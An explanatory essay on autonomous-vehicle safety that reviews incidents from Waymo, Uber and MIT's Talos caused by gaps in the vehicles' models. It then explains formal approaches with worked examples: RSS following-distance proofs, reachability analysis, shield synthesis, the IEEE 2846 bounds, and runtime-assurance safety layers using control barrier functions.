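Some of what went wrong had little to do with missing scenarios. Skynet reversed because its software had inferred an obstacle that did not exist. Talos's map showed room to pass only because a programming bug had made the lane three metres too wide. But Talos's model also did not represent a car that is stopped or creeping and may pull away at any moment, and this omission caused trouble more than once. About an hour and a half before the Skynet collision, Talos had collided with another robot, Caroline, which was driving slowly towards it and which it also perceived as static. Some fifty minutes after the Skynet collision, Talos turned across the path of a third robot for the same reason.

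The MIT team had introduced this gap while fixing another problem. Until June 2007, Talos tried to recognise vehicles. During a trial, its sensors briefly lost a car, the software treated the car as a new arrival when it reappeared, and Talos went out of turn at an intersection. The team then replaced the category "vehicle" with "static" and "moving". Fletcher and colleagues conclude that, apart from the lane bug, the causes of the collision reflected hard trade-offs.

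One remedy, used by several other teams, was to mark a stopped object if it had ever been seen moving. This helps with queuing cars but not with a car that was already parked when the robot arrived. A broader remedy, which the paper proposes but does not test, is to let a planner give up lane boundaries in an emergency before it gives up clearance from other objects. That would help in many other situations too.

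### An order the car no longer acted on

Uber's software discarded information about the past, and a Waymo robotaxi may have done something similar on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's filing on the crash. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

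To behave correctly, the car needs a state variable that records an order to wait and keeps its value until somebody cancels the order. If the state records only what the sensors currently detect, the car loses the order when it stops detecting the officer, and no policy can recover it.

This reading fits the events, but neither AutoSpies nor the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times describes how the software stores such orders. The variable may have existed and been reset too early, which would be a failure of handling. It is also unclear how the repaired software, which Waymo finished installing on 6 November, stores orders. The repair is meant to improve responses to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel, which is a whole class of scenarios. It covers that class if the software keeps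 every order until another replaces it. But if the software only waits a few seconds longer after losing sight of an officer, a long lorry blocking its view could cause the same accident.

An example outside driving isolates the effect of a missing variable. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) simulates a software agent commanding an unmanned naval ship that protects merchant vessels from pirates. Four attacks begin at once, and the ship can reach only one in time. The ship recently received a memo stating that smaller merchant vessels now carry water cannons, with which they can often defend themselves. An agent that leaves water cannons out of its calculation may go to help a vessel that did not need it, and its results suffer. Jones and colleagues designed both the scenario and the omission, so the simulation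 shows how the gap does damage but not how often such gaps occur.

### Thousands of dark traffic signals

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

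This worked early in the power cut. But The Voice of San Francisco reports from a later city hearing that requests mounted as the outage continued into the evening, and the remote workers could not keep up. Cars stood waiting in the road, and Local News Matters puts the number of disabled cars at more than 1,500. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state conference in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

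An example with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a system can fail. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening 10 arrive each minute, and each car gets its answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to be answered, even though the intersections are no harder to cross than before. A model that counts a request as a short delay is therefore badly wrong during the power cut, although it is accurate on a normal evening.

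The model therefore included the dark signal, and the cars mostly handled it well. It left out how each car made the others wait longer. The exception handlers for the blocked lane have a similar gap, but in San Francisco the exceptions happened at the same time across a fleet rather than on a single street.

The best example of an action with an unmodelled effect comes from the same evening. Stopping to ask is cautious for a lone car, but when hundreds do it, they block traffic. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Researchers have begun to include such effects in decision models. A 2024 UMass paper by Choudhury and colleagues describes teams of agents whose tasks are independent but whose side effects depend on what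 the others do. It is hard to find a clear public case of the simpler kind, in which one vehicle's action has a physical effect that its model omits, such as a longer braking distance on ice.

Enough remote workers would have prevented the queue, but choosing that number requires estimating how many cars might request confirmation at the same moment. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller power cuts. The fleet's growth appears to have made an old assumption false, even though the rule stayed the same. Waymo has since been refining the requests to match the current size of its service.

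Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to request help at dark traffic signals (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This covers power cuts of any size, but it would not help after an earthquake that left rubble on a hundred streets, where cars would have other reasons to request help even if the signals worked. Waymo also told the hearing about changes for handling surges in internal alerts, which could cover more causes. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the city and Waymo agree that first responders still have to move stalled cars too often.

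### Two rules about buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had this rule, but they also had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes how the two conflicted. A car would stop for a school bus, determine that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

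Both aims had been in the software for some time, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The change made the software more likely to classify its own car as being in the way. The first known incident occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

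The software represented the bus, its lights and both rules, but it had no ranking of the rules for a situation in which both seemed to apply, so the case supports the argument, but only modestly. Jones and colleagues distinguish conflicts in the rules themselves, which designers can often settle when they write the rules, from conflicts that arise from particular situations, which designers cannot fully anticipate. An engineer who had compared the two bus rules could have ranked them in advance. But in the case of the naval ship and four simultaneous pirate attacks, the conflict is between four instances of the same duty, so no ranking of duties can settle it. The agent has to estimate what each rescue would achieve.

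The correction ranks staying stopped for a school bus above not impeding other vehicles, which covers every encounter where these two aims conflict. It does not specify whether other reasons to wait, such as an officer's raised hand, also rank above not impeding other vehicles.

School-bus incidents continued after the correction, but at least one had a different cause. The model included the right question, but a remote worker answered it incorrectly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

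In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo said every car had it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If NHTSA traces the later incidents to mistakes like the one in Austin, they will be evidence about remote assistance rather than incomplete models. Further conflicts between rules would suggest that Waymo fixed only one instance of a wider fault.

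### Harm that nobody entered as a cost

Jones and colleagues simulate a system doing harm because its objective left that harm out, which no road accident clearly shows. They use the same naval ship, now under urgent orders to return to port when a sailor falls overboard unnoticed. The loss is discovered 20 nautical miles from port, when the ship is 5 to 15 miles past the spot and has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles safely. They first let the agent weigh the value of a rescue against that of reaching port, and over 1,000 runs it balanced the two sensibly.

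In some of those runs, however, the ship turned for port after it had spotted the sailor in the water. The objective counted rescues and returns but omitted the duty to rescue a person after finding them. Jones and colleagues then tried a policy that never abandons a sailor after a sighting, and its totals were nearly the same. A tester who looked only at the totals could therefore have missed the fault. The new rule covers every search in which the ship sights someone, but it does not add any other duty the objective omits.

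The Tempe car offers a partial parallel. Its software braked hard only if braking could prevent a collision, so the rule left out the benefit of hitting a person more slowly. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. But Uber had deliberately chosen the rule because it was concerned about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to brake. After a later change, the software also braked to reduce the speed of impacts it could not prevent, in collisions of every kind.

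### Closed lanes on the freeway

Uber had limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software would not start outside the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge the weather. A system designed like this can leave its operational design domain in a downpour without detecting that it has. The fatal crash, however, happened within the stated conditions, since the road was dry, the route was mapped and Uber permitted testing at night.

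In the closest recent example, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. Some entered an active construction zone, but nobody was hurt. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The published accounts do not establish whether closed lanes were outside Waymo's stated domain or whether the cars failed to recognise cones and signs, which would be a perception problem.

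Waymo was still working on a software fix on 20 November, The Straits Times reported. Its temporary measure was to keep its cars off freeways, which suspends the whole freeway service but avoids every closed freeway lane, including those with cone arrangements that no engineer has thought of. This works because maps reliably show which roads are freeways, while even a good map may not show that a crew closed a lane an hour ago.

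### Whether more careful engineers would have found the gaps

These cases all involve familiar events, such as jaywalking, cars creeping forward at junctions, power failures, and police officers directing traffic. A driving instructor could list them all in an afternoon. One could therefore argue that the incidents show carelessness by particular teams and lend little support to the claim that complete models are infeasible.

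The objection is largely right for Tempe, since Uber knew about the limitation. It is weaker for the other cases, because the software often already included the familiar items. Waymo had rules for dark signals and for school buses, and problems arose when a rule was applied across a larger fleet or interacted with another rule. MIT's difficulty with slow cars resulted from an attempt to make Talos safer.

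Interactions between rules are much harder to list than the rules themselves. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these can never conflict, but engineers still have to decide which ones to examine. The school-bus rules were harmless together until a change to a third component, which predicts what other road users will do. An engineer who had checked the pair in July 2025 and seen the cars behave properly would have had some reason to think it needed no further checking.

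## The case for proofs that hold under stated assumptions

Some researchers respond to such gaps by proving a narrower claim than safety in every scenario and stating the proof's assumptions. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, argue that self-driving cars and drones have become too complex for testing alone to make them safe, and that formal verification can rule out large classes of bad behaviour at design time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that engineers would need to drive 30 billion miles to check whether a car meets a target of one fatality caused by its decisions per billion hours of driving, and would have to start again whenever someone changed a line of the planner's code. A proof about a driving rule still holds after such changes, as long as the car still follows the rule.

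None of these researchers claims that a car can avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is surrounded by other cars and cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. It could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that does not cause accidents. They base their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

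*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the rules as a contract. Each road user must follow them and may assume that others do too. If everyone complies, the proofs rule out collisions in the situations they cover. If a collision does occur, the contract helps identify who broke it.

### A following distance with a proof

The rule about not hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. Let v be the speed of the autonomous rear car and w the speed of the front car. When the front car brakes, the rear car needs up to ρ seconds to respond, and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder until it stops. The front car never brakes harder than B. A gap is safe if the rear car cannot hit the front car while both stay within these limits.

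In the worst case, the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time. The rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car stops after w²/(2B). The gap has to make up the difference:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, while the two-second rule gives only 40 metres. Much of the RSS gap comes from the response time. Hasuo cites an example with the same three acceleration values but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap to about 34 metres.

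The formula compares only where the cars come to rest, so the proof must also rule out a collision before then. It does this by assuming that b is smaller than B. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car must brake at b or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off from a standstill while the gap is unsafe. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and the formula rules one out while the car is responding. The car therefore only has to check a condition on the present positions and speeds to stay safe. It can also check each neighbouring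 car separately and obey the strictest limit, so the work grows linearly with the number of neighbours, rather than exponentially as in a merged decision model.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

The table shows what happens to a car that keeps the 56.5-metre gap when one assumption is false and everything else goes as badly as the model allows.

| What is false | Gap needed | Speed on impact |
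|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m | No collision |
| The rear car brakes at 2 m/s², not 4 | 117 m | 56 km/h |
| The front car stops dead because it hits something | 81.5 m | 51 km/h |
| The response takes 2 seconds, not 1 | 91 m | 60 km/h |

The theorem is true in all four rows, but it applies only to the first. The guarantee also fails abruptly. A car that brakes half as hard as expected still has more than three-quarters of its original speed when it hits the car in front.

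A designer could drop the assumption about the front car's braking by setting B to infinity. The last term of the formula then disappears, and the gap is again 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this option because it treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,170 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres, but only about 830 with gaps of 81.5 metres, a drop of nearly 30%.

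The assumption that b is smaller than B is easy to forget because it does not appear in the formula. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what happens when the rear car has the better brakes, as a sports car behind a loaded lorry would. If we swap the two values in the example, so that b is 8 and B is 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of 1.25 metres. But in the one-second response time the rear car covers 21 metres and the front car only 18, so they collide. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula gives 7.5 metres. The original proof was sound because it stated the condition, but anyone who copied the formula without the proof could have relied on it in cases where the guarantee did not hold.

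Machine-checked proofs make this kind of mistake less likely, because the software rejects any step whose conditions are missing. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents such a proof for the following distance between cars, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

### Every motion within given bounds

RSS needs a separate rule, with its own proof, for each kind of traffic situation. *Reachability analysis* is more general. The designer states where an object might be now and how fast it can move, accelerate and brake. A program then computes the *reachable set*, which contains every position the object could occupy at each later moment. For example, a car 30 metres ahead is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 or accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. One second later, it will be between 36 and 41.5 metres from the observer's original position. That interval covers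 every possible sequence of braking and accelerating without anyone having to list them.

Exact reachable sets are often too hard to compute, so programs usually compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. This overestimate makes the car more cautious but does not invalidate the proof.

The method also works for road users that the car cannot see. The program assumes that a road user may be anywhere in the blind area and computes where they could go. Earlier observations can rule out some of these positions. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) points out that estimates based mainly on the current blind area may include vehicles that could not have stayed hidden until now. Suppose the car saw 40 metres of a side street empty one second ago, and a van now blocks the view. If nothing there can exceed 20 metres per second,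 a vehicle that has since entered from the far end can only be in the far half.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner built on this idea. The planner repeatedly tries out possible trajectories and keeps one only if it passes two tests. The trajectory must avoid collisions if the other road users do what the planner predicts and no hidden road user appears. The car must also be able to reach a safe stop from the end of the trajectory, whatever the visible and hidden road users do within their bounds. If no new trajectory passes, the car carries out the safe stop it verified in the previous planning cycle.

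The test simulated a single-lane road with a crest. The car's target speed is 15 metres per second, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It needs 25.5 metres to stop from its target speed, but near the crest visibility is only 15 metres. To be able to stop for a stationary car just out of sight, it must therefore be travelling at about 11 metres per second or less.

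Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners on this road. The first ignored hidden vehicles, kept its speed, and could not stop in time when a stationary car came into view. The second also ignored them but had a safety filter that checked its plans. After about two seconds the filter made an emergency stop, whether or not there was a car behind the crest. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated sharply until the filter restrained it again. The third planner included hidden vehicles in its planning, slowed down early, and never needed the filter. These results come from one simple road, but they suggest that much of the apparent loss of performance from a worst-case guarantee comes from applying it too late.

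The guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, that it starts in a state from which it can stop safely, and that the computed sets leave nothing out. In the simulation, hidden vehicles could travel at 0 to 20 metres per second, but only in the same direction as the car. An overtaking driver who came over the crest on the wrong side of the road would be outside the set. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they limit reachable sets by traffic rules.

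Other researchers use reachability to bound the machine's own errors. A drone never follows its planned path exactly, and designers commonly guess a safety margin to allow for this. Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *Planning, Fast and Slow*, calculate the margin instead. They treat the problem as a game in which the planned position moves to increase its distance from the drone, the wind pushes in the worst possible way within a stated limit, and the drone moves to reduce the distance. The greatest possible distance between the drone and its planned position becomes the margin around every obstacle. Faster plans need wider margins, so the drone switches to a slower planner when it has to fit through a small gap. They demonstrated the method on a small quadrotor and state its conditions precisely, including the minimum distance at which the sensors must detect an obstacle.

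### Permitted actions from a rule and a simple model

RSS and reachability analysis deal mostly with positions and speeds, while *shield synthesis* handles a wider range of safety rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that uses a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment to compute which actions are permitted in each situation. The resulting *shield* can restrict any planner to those actions, including a learned one that nobody fully understands.

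Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Depending on demand, 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy.

The shield program treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the environment picks any change in the water level that the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The program marks as lost any state from which the environment could force the tank to overflow or run dry. It then marks any earlier state from which the environment could force the game into a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The controller can stay safe forever from the remaining states, so the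 shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of them. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

The result is easy to check by hand. If the controller opens the valve, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close the valve again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. If the controller closes the valve, up to 3 litres may flow out before it can reopen the valve, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres. Between these limits, the shield allows any action that obeys the three-second rule. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model.

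The rough model must allow everything the real tank can do, which is the condition W ⊆ M again, but it only has to describe what matters for the safety rule. It can leave out how the heater uses energy, so such details do not add to the work of computing the shield. This answers the objection that models become too large, at least where the safety rule is simple.

The guarantee no longer holds if the tank behaves in a way the model excludes. When the program solves the game, it counts every such event as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to be safe in environments that fit the model. Suppose the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second. At 4 litres, the shield still lets the controller close the valve. Two seconds later the tank is empty, but the valve rule still requires the valve to stay closed.

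### What counts as foreseeable

All of these methods need someone to choose the bounds. For road vehicles, the 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that a safety model has to consider. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by other road users, which *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022) defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition excludes Hasuo's example of a car that stops dead because a comet hits it, but the standard's scenarios do include some illegal behaviour, such as pedestrians crossing against the signal and drivers ignoring someone else's right of way.

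For each scenario and type of road user, the standard lists the quantities that need a bound. For example, a model for driving behind another vehicle has to include a limit on how hard that vehicle brakes. A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps developers choose values for these bounds.

Those numbers can determine whether the car is able to pass at all. The working group's review of earlier research found top speeds of 1.8 metres per second for pedestrians who were walking, 4 for joggers and 12.4 for people running across a road, which is about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. The car that passes a garbage truck with one metre of clearance already has to crawl if a hidden pedestrian might be jogging. If it had to allow for someone running at 12.4 metres per second, no speed would be slow enough to pass the truck, because the runner would cover that metre in less than a tenth of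 a second, before the car had begun to brake.

Regulators have set a few bounds themselves. A German rule allows manufacturers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Using this limit in the RSS example would increase the gap from 56.5 to 61.5 metres.

According to Jack Weast, who co-wrote the corrected following-distance formula, the alternative to agreeing on bounds is never to deploy the cars. In Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, he recalls that some people accepted only perfect safety, in which case autonomous vehicles "would never ship". Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber are among the companies that now vote in the working group (IEEE (2026)), so the firms that have to meet the assumptions also help to write them.

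IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios and does not cover perception or prediction errors. An amendment has since added lane changes and more types of road user (IEEE).

### Making the assumptions truer

Safety bounds that hold in every scenario tend to be too conservative to be useful. Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with different road surfaces and brakes. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the minimum gap is 727 metres. If both have ordinary grip on a dry road, it is about 40 metres. A single rule that covered both cases would make the car keep a gap of more than 700 metres even on a dry road.

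They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs. One piece might be flat, dry motorway, and another a steep hill with patches of ice. Each has its own bounds and its own proof, and the car switches between them as conditions change. Near freezing, it would switch to the ice rules before driving onto a bridge, even if its sensors had detected no ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would switch to a very slow mode, because a child might follow. Outside all the defined pieces, it would usually stop.

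Narrowing the domain makes an assumption such as "the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared" far more likely to be true while the car relies on it, but the car then has to determine correctly which piece of the domain it is in. Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it lets engineers prove safety within each piece and separately estimate whether the car has chosen the right one, which they cannot prove. Engineers can also test each piece on a track, at the worst values its bounds allow.

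That answer works well for conditions that change slowly and that the car can measure. It is weaker when conditions change halfway through a manoeuvre. If a car starts braking on dry tarmac at the top of a hill and reaches ice partway down, the piece it chose for dry tarmac is wrong for the rest of the hill. The car would have to apply the ice rules from the top, so it would need to infer that there may be ice before reaching it.

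### Whether the gap has only moved

Critics object that these methods move the gap from the model into the assumptions. In the discussion below *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one commenter argues that RSS proves the absence of accidents only in a highly simplified toy world, and that getting from there to real roads is the whole difficulty. The road may be slippery, the software may misread its layout, and pedestrians have not agreed to follow RSS. Another commenter, Tom Dietterich, concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would require the system to measure perfectly how much it does not know. Koopman and colleagues give examples that support this objection. They mention that the following distance could be invalidated if a boulder falls in front of the lead car, brakes fade from overheating, or a lorry spills slime eels across the road. These are only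 examples, and the qualification problem implies that no list of such events could be complete.

The Tempe crash shows how much can depend on an assumption about perception. A defender of RSS in the same discussion notes that its rules require a car to brake for pedestrians who enter the road at a safe distance, even if they do not have priority. Uber's car had room to stop, and such a rule would have made it brake if the software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian, but it never did.

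*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* gained the qualification in its title after its author accepted part of the criticism. The author also changed a sentence that said such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong, replacing "have" with "cause". Dietterich had suggested the phrase "modulo assumptions", and had also suggested that the field measure progress by having researchers state their assumptions explicitly and try to shrink them. On this view, moving the gap into stated assumptions is worthwhile because people can examine them.

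A proof's assumptions can often be checked while the system is running. A car that assumes it can brake at 4 metres per second squared can compare the braking it requests with the braking it gets. If it measures only 2, it can increase its gap from 56.5 to 117 metres before it next needs to stop in an emergency. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could apply their brakes occasionally to make this check. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that measure how well a simulation agrees with it. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that when the environment does something a shield's model excludes, the event reveals that the model is wrong. In the leaking tank, a drop of 2 litres in one second is enough to show this.

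Some assumptions are easier to check than others. A car can test its own brakes in advance but not those of the car in front, though a company with a large fleet can count how often drivers exceed the assumed braking limit and adjust it. No measurement gives warning of the boulder, and by the time the front car has stopped dead, the gap is too short. The water tank has the same problem if the leak starts just after the valve closes at 4 litres. The monitor detects the leak after one second, but the tank is empty a second later unless the controller breaks the rule about the valve.

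Monitoring also cannot test an assumption that nobody has stated. A monitor for the bounds in the following-distance formula would not raise an alarm if the car drove towards a live cable on the road. Stating the assumptions still has an advantage over leaving them inside a planner's code. After an accident, investigators can establish whether a listed assumption failed or one was missing from the list, and engineers can add the missing assumption for every car that uses the same proof. Hasuo similarly argues in favour of RSS that, although the full set of rules may seem endless, each rule stays proved once it has been proved, so the set of proved rules can only grow.

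## The case for a separate layer that can override the planner

A proof about a driving rule protects passengers only if the car follows the rule, and a large planner, especially a learned one, may be too complex for anyone to verify that it always does. In *runtime assurance*, engineers instead verify only a *safety layer*, a small program that checks every action the planner proposes and can overrule it. Its two main parts are a monitor, which accepts or rejects each action, and a *fallback*, a simple manoeuvre or controller that takes over when the monitor rejects one.

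In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a separate layer that can override the planner as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. Its main attraction is that the layer does not become harder to verify as the planner grows, and engineers need not verify it again when they change the planner. Shields are one version of this approach.

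### Sha's sorting program

The approach goes back to Lui Sha's *Simplex architecture*. Sha's student Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. A small wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program returns a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

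A vehicle poses a harder problem, because the system often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct before carrying it out. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the system carries out the command, giving it "the benefit of doubt". The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

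Self-driving cars have no equivalent of the 747's controller. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-wrote, reports that nobody has built a backup that can do everything a self-driving car needs without essentially copying its existing software. The paper's safety layer therefore only has to bring the car to a safe state, not finish the journey.

### One control cycle

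Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and a faulty planner keeps asking it to accelerate at 2. Ten times a second, the system goes through three steps:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the car's position and speed a tenth of a second later if it carries out that action.
3. If the car could still stop before the wall from there, it carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback applies the brakes.

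With invented starting values of 12 metres and 10 metres per second, the first two cycles go as follows.

| Predicted state | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After accelerating once | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | Accept |
| After accelerating twice | 9.96 m | 10.4 m/s | 10.82 m | Reject and brake |

The car brakes from 10.99 metres and stops 0.59 metres from the wall.

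In this example, a monitor that rejected only actions that would cause a collision within the next tenth of a second would intervene too late. It would let the car accelerate until the car was one metre from the wall and travelling at 12 metres per second. The brakes would then come on, and the car would hit the wall at 11.6 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres an hour.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which no accident has happened yet. The *safe set* is a part of it that the system, once inside, never has to leave. In symbols, if x(t) is the state at time t and C is the safe set, then under the fallback

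x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀.

This is the *invariance condition*. For the car, let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and b its braking rate. While it is moving forwards, the safe set contains the states in which

h = 2bd − v² ≥ 0,

which says that the stopping distance v²/(2b) is no more than d. As the car brakes, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate b, so h changes at the rate −2bv + 2vb = 0. The margin h stays constant until the car stops, and braking therefore never takes the car out of the safe set.

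The proof for the whole system starts with the car in the safe set. In each cycle, either the monitor has checked that the planner's action keeps the car there, or the fallback keeps it there. The proof does not depend on how the planner works, but it does depend on the brakes delivering 5 metres per second squared and on the monitor having the right distance.

Few systems have a safe set that can be written as a one-line formula. For the others, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it ends in a state where the system can remain indefinitely. For example, a car can park, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. If the fallback program finds no new escape route in some cycle, the system can follow the last one that passed the check. The planner that Nyberg and colleagues tested on a hill crest does this.

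### The smallest change to an action

A monitor that switches between the planner and full braking can make the ride unpleasant. Near the edge of the safe set, it may switch back and forth rapidly, which also wears out the machinery. A gentler method is to *filter* the planner's action, changing it only as much as safety requires.

The usual tool is a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that is zero or more throughout the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

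∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which the safety margin h is changing. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin is therefore allowed to shrink quickly while it is large, but not at the edge of the safe set, where h is zero. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's action u*, by minimising ‖u − u*‖².

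For the car, u is its acceleration. If we choose α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes u ≤ −b + kh/(2v). The table shows the result at 10 metres per second with k = 1 per second.

| Distance to wall | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s², as requested |
| 24 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s², as requested |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 16 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
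| 12 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The limit never requires more braking than the car can produce. At this speed, the filter starts to intervene at 24 metres, whereas the switching monitor would not intervene until about 11 metres. A larger k makes the intervention later and more abrupt. With k = 5, the filter would not act until 12.8 metres.

The Robotarium is a laboratory that lets people control its small robots by submitting code over the internet. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, so the laboratory filters the robots' commands, changing them only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

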